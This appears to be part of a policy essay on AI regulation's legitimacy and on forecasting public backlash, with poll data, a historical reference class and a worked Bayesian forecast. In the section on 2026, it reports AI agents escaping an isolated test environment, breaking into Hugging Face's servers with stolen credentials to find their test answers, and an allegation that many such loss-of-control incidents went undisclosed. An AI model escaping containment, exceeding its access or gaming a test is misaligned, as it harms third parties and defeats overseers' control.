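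Some of that secrecy may be justified, since a published test for hacking ability could help a developer train a model to pass it, but it is harder to see why the scheme's legal basis has to be secret. The 28 organisations that signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that secrecy would erode public trust, and that rules known only to the largest companies would help those companies against smaller rivals.

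The people affected had little say. AI companies could negotiate with officials, but a hospital or a small firm that relied on Fable had no chance to do so before it lost the model. The public also can't judge the results while the tests remain classified.

In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate agreement with the White House. Duball describes it as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post reports that one aim is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But the promises remain voluntary,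 and Stan (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, so O'Neill's question about who guards the guardians also applies here.

Americans' opinion of AI's pace barely changed between February, before any of this happened, and September. Most people have probably never heard of the framework, and even an unfair procedure can't affect the opinion of people who don't know about it.

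### Europe and Utah

The European Union's AI Act has a much clearer legal basis. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed it in 2024, and its text is public. It bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. It also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commerce Department's directive had much the same effect on Anthropic. But the Commission may use its power only to enforce published duties, and a company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

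Like other schemes, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as an imperfect screen for risk. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Most of the Act's results are also still to come. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that the EU's approach best matches what people want in the seven countries they studied, and that the American approach matches least well, even among Americans. They argue that rules which match public preferences are more legitimate, but this is only partly right, because a government can do what people want without asking them. Europeans remain less enthusiastic about AI than people in much of Asia, so properly made law does not seem to have been enough to win them over.

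Utah is regulating one narrow use of AI in stages. On 5 October 2026 it began a trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

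The stages tie the AI's freedom to evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how much evidence they can provide. If a doctor finds no serious errors among n patients, the true error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3 ÷ n:

3 ÷ 100 = 3 percent after the first stage, and 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6 percent after the second.

That is reasonable protection against common mistakes, but not against rare ones. If the AI caused a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among the first 500 would be

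1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or one in twenty. Acne creams seldom do serious harm, so the trial can afford this. The same schedule would be far too short for a drug that occasionally stops the heart.

The Utah trial also avoids several difficulties that set advanced AI apart. The product has one use, doctors can count its errors, and a patient who doesn't want it can see a doctor instead. The trial is therefore a good example for approving particular services, but it offers little guidance on whether to release a model like Mythos, which anyone could put to thousands of uses on the first day.

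### Whom people would trust

In October 2026 the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48 percent chose independent experts from outside both government and the industry. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration came next with 33 percent. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted none of the listed bodies.

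Respondents could choose three options, so the 33 percent for a new agency doesn't mean that the other two-thirds distrust one. The options are also hypothetical, which probably makes them more appealing. A new agency has no past scandals, but once open, it would answer to a president, and trust in it could divide by party, as trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. Independent experts would also become less independent once someone had to appoint and pay them.

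Experts also have no legal power of their own, so they could supply trust but not lawful authority. A regulator created by Congress, with experts serving fixed terms, might combine the two. There is public demand for something like this. In the United States, 66 percent of people want more regulation of AI and 12 percent want less. Even among frequent users, 62 percent want more.

British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI regulation, surveyed 1,928 adults in late 2025. According to a summary by Parker, who works there, 89 percent thought it important that AI is regulated independently, and 84 percent were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's. Most wanted the government or regulators to be able to remove harmful AI tools (85 percent) and to require safety tests (82 percent).

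The same share, 89 percent, agreed that AI products should not go on sale until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. This is less strict than it sounds, because few people will tell a pollster that they want unsafe products, and the question doesn't define what would count as proof. It is more telling that only 38 percent thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

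Britain's government also has a problem with its mandate. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Parker notes that eighteen months after the election, it had not proposed a bill. The people who expected AI to harm them most, such as older people and those without a degree, also felt least able to influence how the country governs it.

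In the Nesta poll, 52 percent of Britons wanted the public involved before AI enters public services, while 20 percent would leave the decision to technical specialists. Public backing mattered most to 46 percent, and saving money mattered most to 18 percent.

Consulting people may also change their minds. Nesta ran workshops on Magic Notes, an AI tool that takes notes for social workers, and afterwards 74 percent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. TechRound compares this with the 13 percent who were satisfied with the existing social care process beforehand. But the two questions measure different things, so they don't show how far opinion of the tool moved. People who spend hours testing a product with its makers' cooperation may also view it more favourably than people who only hear about it.

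Involving people can also make them more concerned. The organisers of the GM Nation? consultation concluded in their official report that people's concerns grew as they learned more about genetic modification. A government that consults people about AI has to be prepared for this, because the people affected have no say if their answer can't change the decision.

### Should governments build trust so that people accept AI?

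The case for trust-building, which the Tony Blair Institute makes for Britain, rests on five premises.

1. AI will bring large benefits, but only if people accept it. This is partly true. A hospital can't easily use AI on patients who refuse it, but Americans took up chatbots in large numbers without much confidence in their regulation.

2. People are now more reluctant than the danger justifies. Nobody can establish this for advanced AI in general without an agreed estimate of the danger. It may be true of particular products that somebody has tested well.

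3. Distrust of regulators is an important reason for the reluctance. The evidence is weak. Parker cites a survey in which 72 percent of Britons said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, ten points more than two years before. But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and being comfortable with AI is not the same as using it. Her better evidence concerns professionals. Most British family doctors in one study saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI, and many police forces have hesitated to use newer biometric technology without a clear legal framework. A doctor has to answer for a mistake, so she has a practical reason to wait for rules that most members of the public lack.

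4. Governments know how to raise trust. They know that admitting a drawback can help, but research on repairing lost trust is thin.

5. It would be good if people accepted AI more. This is the premise that critics reject, since acceptance is not a goal in itself. If a product is dangerous, or nobody has checked it, people are right to refuse it. O'Neill's warning about misplaced trust applies here, as it did to British beef.

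Defenders of trust-building can reply that refusal has costs even when it is warranted. Suppose that an AI tool for diagnosis has a 70 percent chance of being sound, in which case it is worth 10 units of health to each patient, and a 30 percent chance of having a fault that costs each patient 30. Nobody has tested it. A patient who accepts it can expect

(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 30) = −2 units,

so she is right to refuse. But the tool is more likely to be sound than not, and if it is, every patient who refuses loses 10 units of health.

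The reply is correct, but it supports testing and not persuasion. A campaign that talked patients into using the untested tool would cost them 2 units each on average. A regulator that could reliably detect the fault, and approved the tool only if it was sound, would give them

0.7 × 10 = 7 units,

less whatever the test cost. Patients would still have to believe the regulator, so it would need their trust. But it could ask for that trust by publishing how it tested the tool and what it found.

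## Forecasting a backlash against AI

A forecast about public opinion is useful only if people who disagree now would later agree on whether it came true. Vague forecasts don't meet this standard because people can always find evidence to support them. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans use AI at least once a week, which someone could cite as a sign of acceptance, even though 53 percent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

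### Questions with a definite answer

A backlash stops, reverses or restricts a deployment, so the questions should concern decisions with legal force. Each needs a place, a date and a threshold. For the United States in 2027, a forecaster might ask:

- Will a statute take effect in any state that forbids employers, for at least six months, to let AI reject job applicants?
- Will a public authority order the withdrawal of an AI service that an authority had approved, and will the service stay off the market for at least 90 days?
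- Will at least 50 counties or municipalities adopt binding bans on new data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity?

Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can reverse its answer. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul halted new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts on 14 July 2026. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country, but she imposed it by executive order, so it wouldn't count as a statute. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on sites above 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it. The answer to a question about whether any state would "turn against data centres" would have been open to dispute.

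The Commerce Department's action in June 2026 took Anthropic's Fable off the market for 19 days, which is too short to meet the 90-day requirement. The action also wouldn't count because no authority had approved Fable. Utah has approved an AI that prescribes acne treatments, so an order to shut it down for three months would count.

Classifying ballot results requires a rule about direction, because a yes vote can restrict data centres in one town and permit them in another. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) codes every result as either "Restrict" or "Allow". It includes only measures whose question is itself about data centres, and it counts advisory votes, which a forecaster interested in legal force should leave out.

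### Why a majority in a poll is not enough

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 77 percent of Americans said AI companies should stop or slow down. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. If a backlash were defined as a majority in a poll, it would already have happened.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI. But in the same month, only 7 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. Politicians who ignored the preference for caution therefore had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

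People can also have a low opinion of AI without wanting to give it up. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent of Americans said in October 2026 that AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally.

A majority's opinion takes effect when people get a binding vote. In Ohio, 71 percent of people favoured a temporary ban on building data centres, but the state still had more than 200 in operation. On 3 November 2026, though, voters in individual Ohio towns could decide for themselves. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centres outright. Four other Ohio towns banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

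### A reference class

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a reference class of similar cases. The reference class below has 12 cases, each pairing a technology with a place. The event counts as having happened if, within ten years of the technology's arrival, a national authority or the EU halted most new use or approvals, or withdrew its own recommendation, for at least six months.

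| Technology and place | In use from | Trust in the regulator | Halted within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, EU | 1996 | Fairly high: 61% approved of their government's work in 1999 | Yes, 1998 |
| GM food, United States | 1996 | Low: 63% said the government lacked the tools | No |
| HPV vaccine, Japan | 2009 | No national figure | Yes, 2013 |
| HPV vaccine, Ireland | 2010 | No national figure | No, though uptake fell |
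| Dengue vaccine, Philippines | 2016 | High among parents in one small study | Yes, 2017 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, United States | 2017 | High among foreign regulators | Yes, 2019 |
| Fracking for shale gas, England | 2011 | Not known | Yes, 2011, after small earthquakes |
| Nuclear power, United States | 1957 | Not known | No |
| Microwave ovens, United States | 1967 | Not known | No |
| In vitro fertilisation, Britain | 1978 | Not known | No |
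| Mobile phones, Britain | 1985 | Not known | No |
| Social media, United States | 2004 | Low in a later international survey | No |

Authorities halted five of the 12, or 42 percent, within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the annual rate is

1 − (7 ÷ 12)^(1/10) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. This is a rough figure. Even if someone had drawn the 12 cases at random, the true ten-year rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 19 and 68 percent. All five halts also came within four years of the technology's arrival. ChatGPT is now slightly older than that, but AI agents that act on their own are newer, so it is hard to say how old AI is for this purpose.

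The reference class includes regulators' safety decisions, such as the grounding of the 737 MAX, as well as halts that the public demanded. Excluding the safety decisions would lower the base rate. It would also require someone to judge why officials acted, which is often impossible.

Trust in regulators doesn't help identify which technologies were halted. GM food in America and social media weren't halted, although the public had little trust in their regulators, whereas all three cases with signs of high trust ended in a halt. These five cases show that a halt doesn't require a distrusted regulator, but they are too few to show that trust makes a halt more likely.

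### How famous cases inflate the base rate

The 12 cases are not a random sample. The GM moratorium and the collapses in vaccination are in the class because people wrote about them, and nobody writes the history of a backlash that never came. Someone who listed only the famous halts would find five in five. Adding another dozen uneventful technologies, such as contact lenses, cash machines and satellite navigation, would give

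5 ÷ 24 = 21 percent

in ten years, or a little over 2 percent a year. A better method would be to take a list that somebody compiled for another purpose, such as the 30 hazards in the 1978 survey of risk perception, and look up what happened to every item on it.

The local votes on data centres in November 2026 are a good guide to what happens once a measure reaches the ballot, but a very poor guide to what will happen in a typical town. Trapnell counted 41 such measures in ten states, and 40 of them went against data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments in general. The United States has about 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so only about one in a thousand held such a vote. Those that did were mostly places where people were already fighting over a data centre.

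### Facial recognition and robotaxis

The table omits two earlier restrictions on AI because cities and a state agency imposed them. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. More than a dozen other cities and towns followed, even though 56 percent of Americans told Pew in 2019 that they trusted the police to use the technology responsibly. Some of the restrictions didn't last. New Orleans, for example, relaxed its 2020 ban in 2022.

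The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permission to operate driverless cars much faster. In August 2023 a California commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Its competitor Waymo continued to operate in San Francisco.

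Cruise's suspension would count as the withdrawal of an approved service, but not as a halt to robotaxis. San Francisco's ban would count as a restriction on a class of use, though residents could still use facial recognition to unlock their phones.

These cases also show how much the answer depends on the number of places in the question. Suppose that each of the 50 states has a 5 percent chance of halting some use of AI next year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is

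1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

States copy each other, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a condition is much easier to meet somewhere in America than in Ohio alone, and a forecaster who confuses the two can be wrong by a factor of nearly 20.

### A worked forecast

Consider the question of whether a federal authority will halt a whole class of AI use across the United States for at least six months, starting in 2027. The reference class suggests about 5 percent. Bayes' rule gives a way to adjust that figure for new evidence. It works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

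new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how often a signal appears before a backlash divided by how often it appears when no backlash follows. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical situations like the present one. Its numbers are illustrative, except the 5 percent base rate.

| Signal | 50 cases with a backlash | 950 cases without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust in the regulator | 36 (72%) | 570 (60%) | 1.2 |
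| Visible incident with an official reversal | 30 (60%) | 95 (10%) | 6 |
| Sharp rise in the priority people give the issue | 29 (58%) | 119 (12.5%) | 4.6 |
| Both the incident and the rise in priority | 27 (54%) | 76 (8%) | 6.75 |

An official reversal means that an authority takes back an earlier assurance, for example by admitting that its approval rested on faulty tests. The reversal has to come before the halt and be separate from it, because otherwise the forecast would use the outcome to predict itself.

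The starting odds are 50 ÷ 950 = 0.053. Low trust raises them to 0.053 × 1.2 = 0.063. This raises the forecast probability from 5 percent to 0.063 ÷ 1.063, or 5.9 percent, an increase of less than one percentage point.

Low trust is a weak predictor of a backlash because it is common whether or not one follows. Even if every backlash had begun with a distrusted regulator, the ratio could be no higher than 100 ÷ 60 = 1.7, and the forecast would reach only 8 percent. Low trust in AI regulation has also been nearly constant for three years, so it is not evidence that 2027 will be different. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and this has barely changed since 2023.

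A sudden fall in trust might predict a backlash better than a low level does. But the largest recent fall, among Democrats, came with a change of president and a rise in trust among Republicans, so treating it as a sign of a nationwide backlash against AI would have been a mistake.

The incident with an official reversal matters far more. Together with low trust, it gives

0.053 × 1.2 × 6 = 0.38,

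or a probability of about 27 percent. Without low trust the figure would be 24 percent.

### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that the signals are independent among cases with the same outcome, meaning that the presence of one does not change the probability of the other. An incident and a rise in public concern are clearly not independent. In the invented data, most incidents bring a sharp rise in the priority people give the issue, whether or not a backlash follows.

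Someone who multiplied the two ratios anyway would get 0.053 × 6 × 4.6 = 1.46, or a probability of 59 percent. The correct answer comes from counting the cases that show both signals:

27 ÷ (27 + 76) = 0.26,

or 26 percent. The incident alone already gave 24 percent, so the rise in priority adds two points, not 35.

Forecasters are especially likely to count the same evidence more than once after a scandal, because headlines, falling trust, Senate hearings and polls showing alarm may all follow from a single event. One precaution is to ask how surprising each new signal would be to someone who already knew about the incident. A signal that wouldn't surprise them at all should hardly change the forecast.

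### The year 2026 as a test

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes how the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test.

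If frightening news turns people against a technology, this news should have turned them against AI. The table compares opinion before and after it, and also includes UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from September.

| Measure | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
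| Favourable minus unfavourable views of AI (Boudreau) | +8 (December 2025) | −9 (September) |
| AI among the top five priorities (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
| Oppose a data centre in their community (Boudreau) | 32% (December 2025) | 58% (September) |
| The same, in other polls (Quinnipiac University Poll, then UMass Poll) | 65% (March) | 65% (September) |

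The share expecting harm did not rise, and its change from 55 to 53 percent is within the margin of error, which was 3.3 points in March. Favourable views fell, but the earlier figure dates from seven months before the announcement. Quinnipiac had found only 44 percent expecting more harm than good in April 2025, which suggests that much of the decline in opinion had probably happened by March 2026.

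Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell only slightly, from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026. Salience, the priority people give an issue regardless of which side they take, changed more. It rose by four points in the eight months before August and by ten points in the next two months.

The break-in was a visible incident, but it involved no official reversal because no agency had vouched for the agents, so its likelihood ratio should be smaller than 6. With low trust and a ratio of 2, again purely illustrative, the forecast probability of a federal halt would be about 11 percent.

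### What stopped something, and why

Several restrictions followed in 2026, but the break-in caused few of them. New York's moratorium on data centers came a week before OpenAI's announcement. It lasts up to a year and is meant to protect the environment and the energy grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

Most opponents of data centres give similar reasons. In March, 72 percent of people who opposed one in their community cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Some opponents in the UMass poll did mention a general distrust of AI and the industry. But a town may ban a data centre for the same reasons it would ban a quarry, so although these bans are a good measure of opposition to data centres, they are a doubtful measure of opposition to AI.

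*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that in a survey of 2,980 Americans that October, 71 percent had no trust at all in big technology companies to act in society's interest over data centres, and 59 percent had none in the national government. The survey offers some support for the popular claim, since distrust and opposition go together nationally. But it can't show that distrust came first, and it doesn't compare towns that restricted data centres with towns that didn't.

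The school bans are closer to a rejection of AI itself. In March, New York City's education department proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about AI to individual teachers. Parents protested, the schools chancellor admitted in June that the draft had "missed the mark", and on 2 September the city banned AI for students up to eighth grade. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on school devices for all of its 378,000 students.

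Organised groups had been campaigning in both cities. In New York, teachers, parents and students had formed a coalition the previous autumn to demand a moratorium. Both districts had also banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and relaxed the bans within a year. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, thinks relaxing the new moratoriums would almost certainly meet organised opposition, which did not exist the first time. That is plausible, but a forecaster should still expect some temporary bans to lapse.

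The clearest legal consequence of the break-in came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. California wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

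At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users. These lawsuits don't count as a backlash yet, because filing a lawsuit doesn't stop anything. They would count if a judge ordered OpenAI to suspend some of its tests or products.

### Does salience predict better?

There is a good argument for using salience to forecast a backlash. Legislators have limited time and voters have one vote, so an opinion matters politically only if people care enough to act on it. In 2026, a year of new restrictions, the priority people gave AI tripled, while trust and the expectation of harm hardly changed. Gaskell and colleagues' suspicion about the volume of news on GM food is consistent with this argument.

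The timing gives less support to the idea that public concern led to the restrictions. When New York imposed its moratorium in July, national salience was still at most around 11 percent, and 14 state legislatures had already introduced bills to restrict data centres. Most of the rise in salience came afterwards, so the restrictions and the campaigning before the midterm elections may have made people care about AI. The series also has only four readings, and one year in one country is a single test.

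AI is still a modest priority for the public. In October, 21 percent put it among their top five issues, about the same as crime or taxes, while 61 percent chose inflation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI, but many of them presumably voted on the cost of living.

So salience was probably a better guide than trust or general attitudes in 2026, but nobody could have predicted from a national figure that Piqua would ban data centres and Harwood would not. To predict that, a forecaster needed to know whether residents had organised and whether somebody had the power to say no by a fixed date. Data Center Watch notes that candidates in several states have blamed election defeats on their support for data centres. They may be wrong about why they lost, but other politicians who believe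 them will become more cautious.

To compare the predictors properly, researchers would measure salience, attitudes and trust in every state in January and make a separate set of forecasts from each. At the end of the year, they would square the difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting a halt as 1 and no halt as 0, and average the results for each measure. A forecast of 30 percent would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the halt happened and 0.3² = 0.09 if it didn't. The measure with the lowest average would be the best predictor.

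### Indicators to watch

The most useful indicators are those that can change before a decision and are not all consequences of the same news story.

| Indicator | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share putting AI among their top five issues | Navigator Research | Few readings; a national figure can't show where a halt will come |
| Opposition to a local data centre | UMass Poll | Reflects electricity bills and water as well as AI |
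| State bills and moratoriums | Data Center Watch | Most bills fail, and the service sells its reports to people worried about opposition |
| Scheduled local votes | Redbud Consulting | Covers only places where a dispute has reached the ballot |
| School policies | Klein, in Education Week | Districts have reversed bans within months |
| Court orders against AI companies | Filings in California's suit against OpenAI | Courts are slow, and a complaint contains allegations, not findings |
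| Official reversals | Regulators' own notices | Rare, and sometimes simultaneous with the halt itself |
| Confidence in the government to regulate AI | Fox News polls | Almost constant, so it says little about timing |
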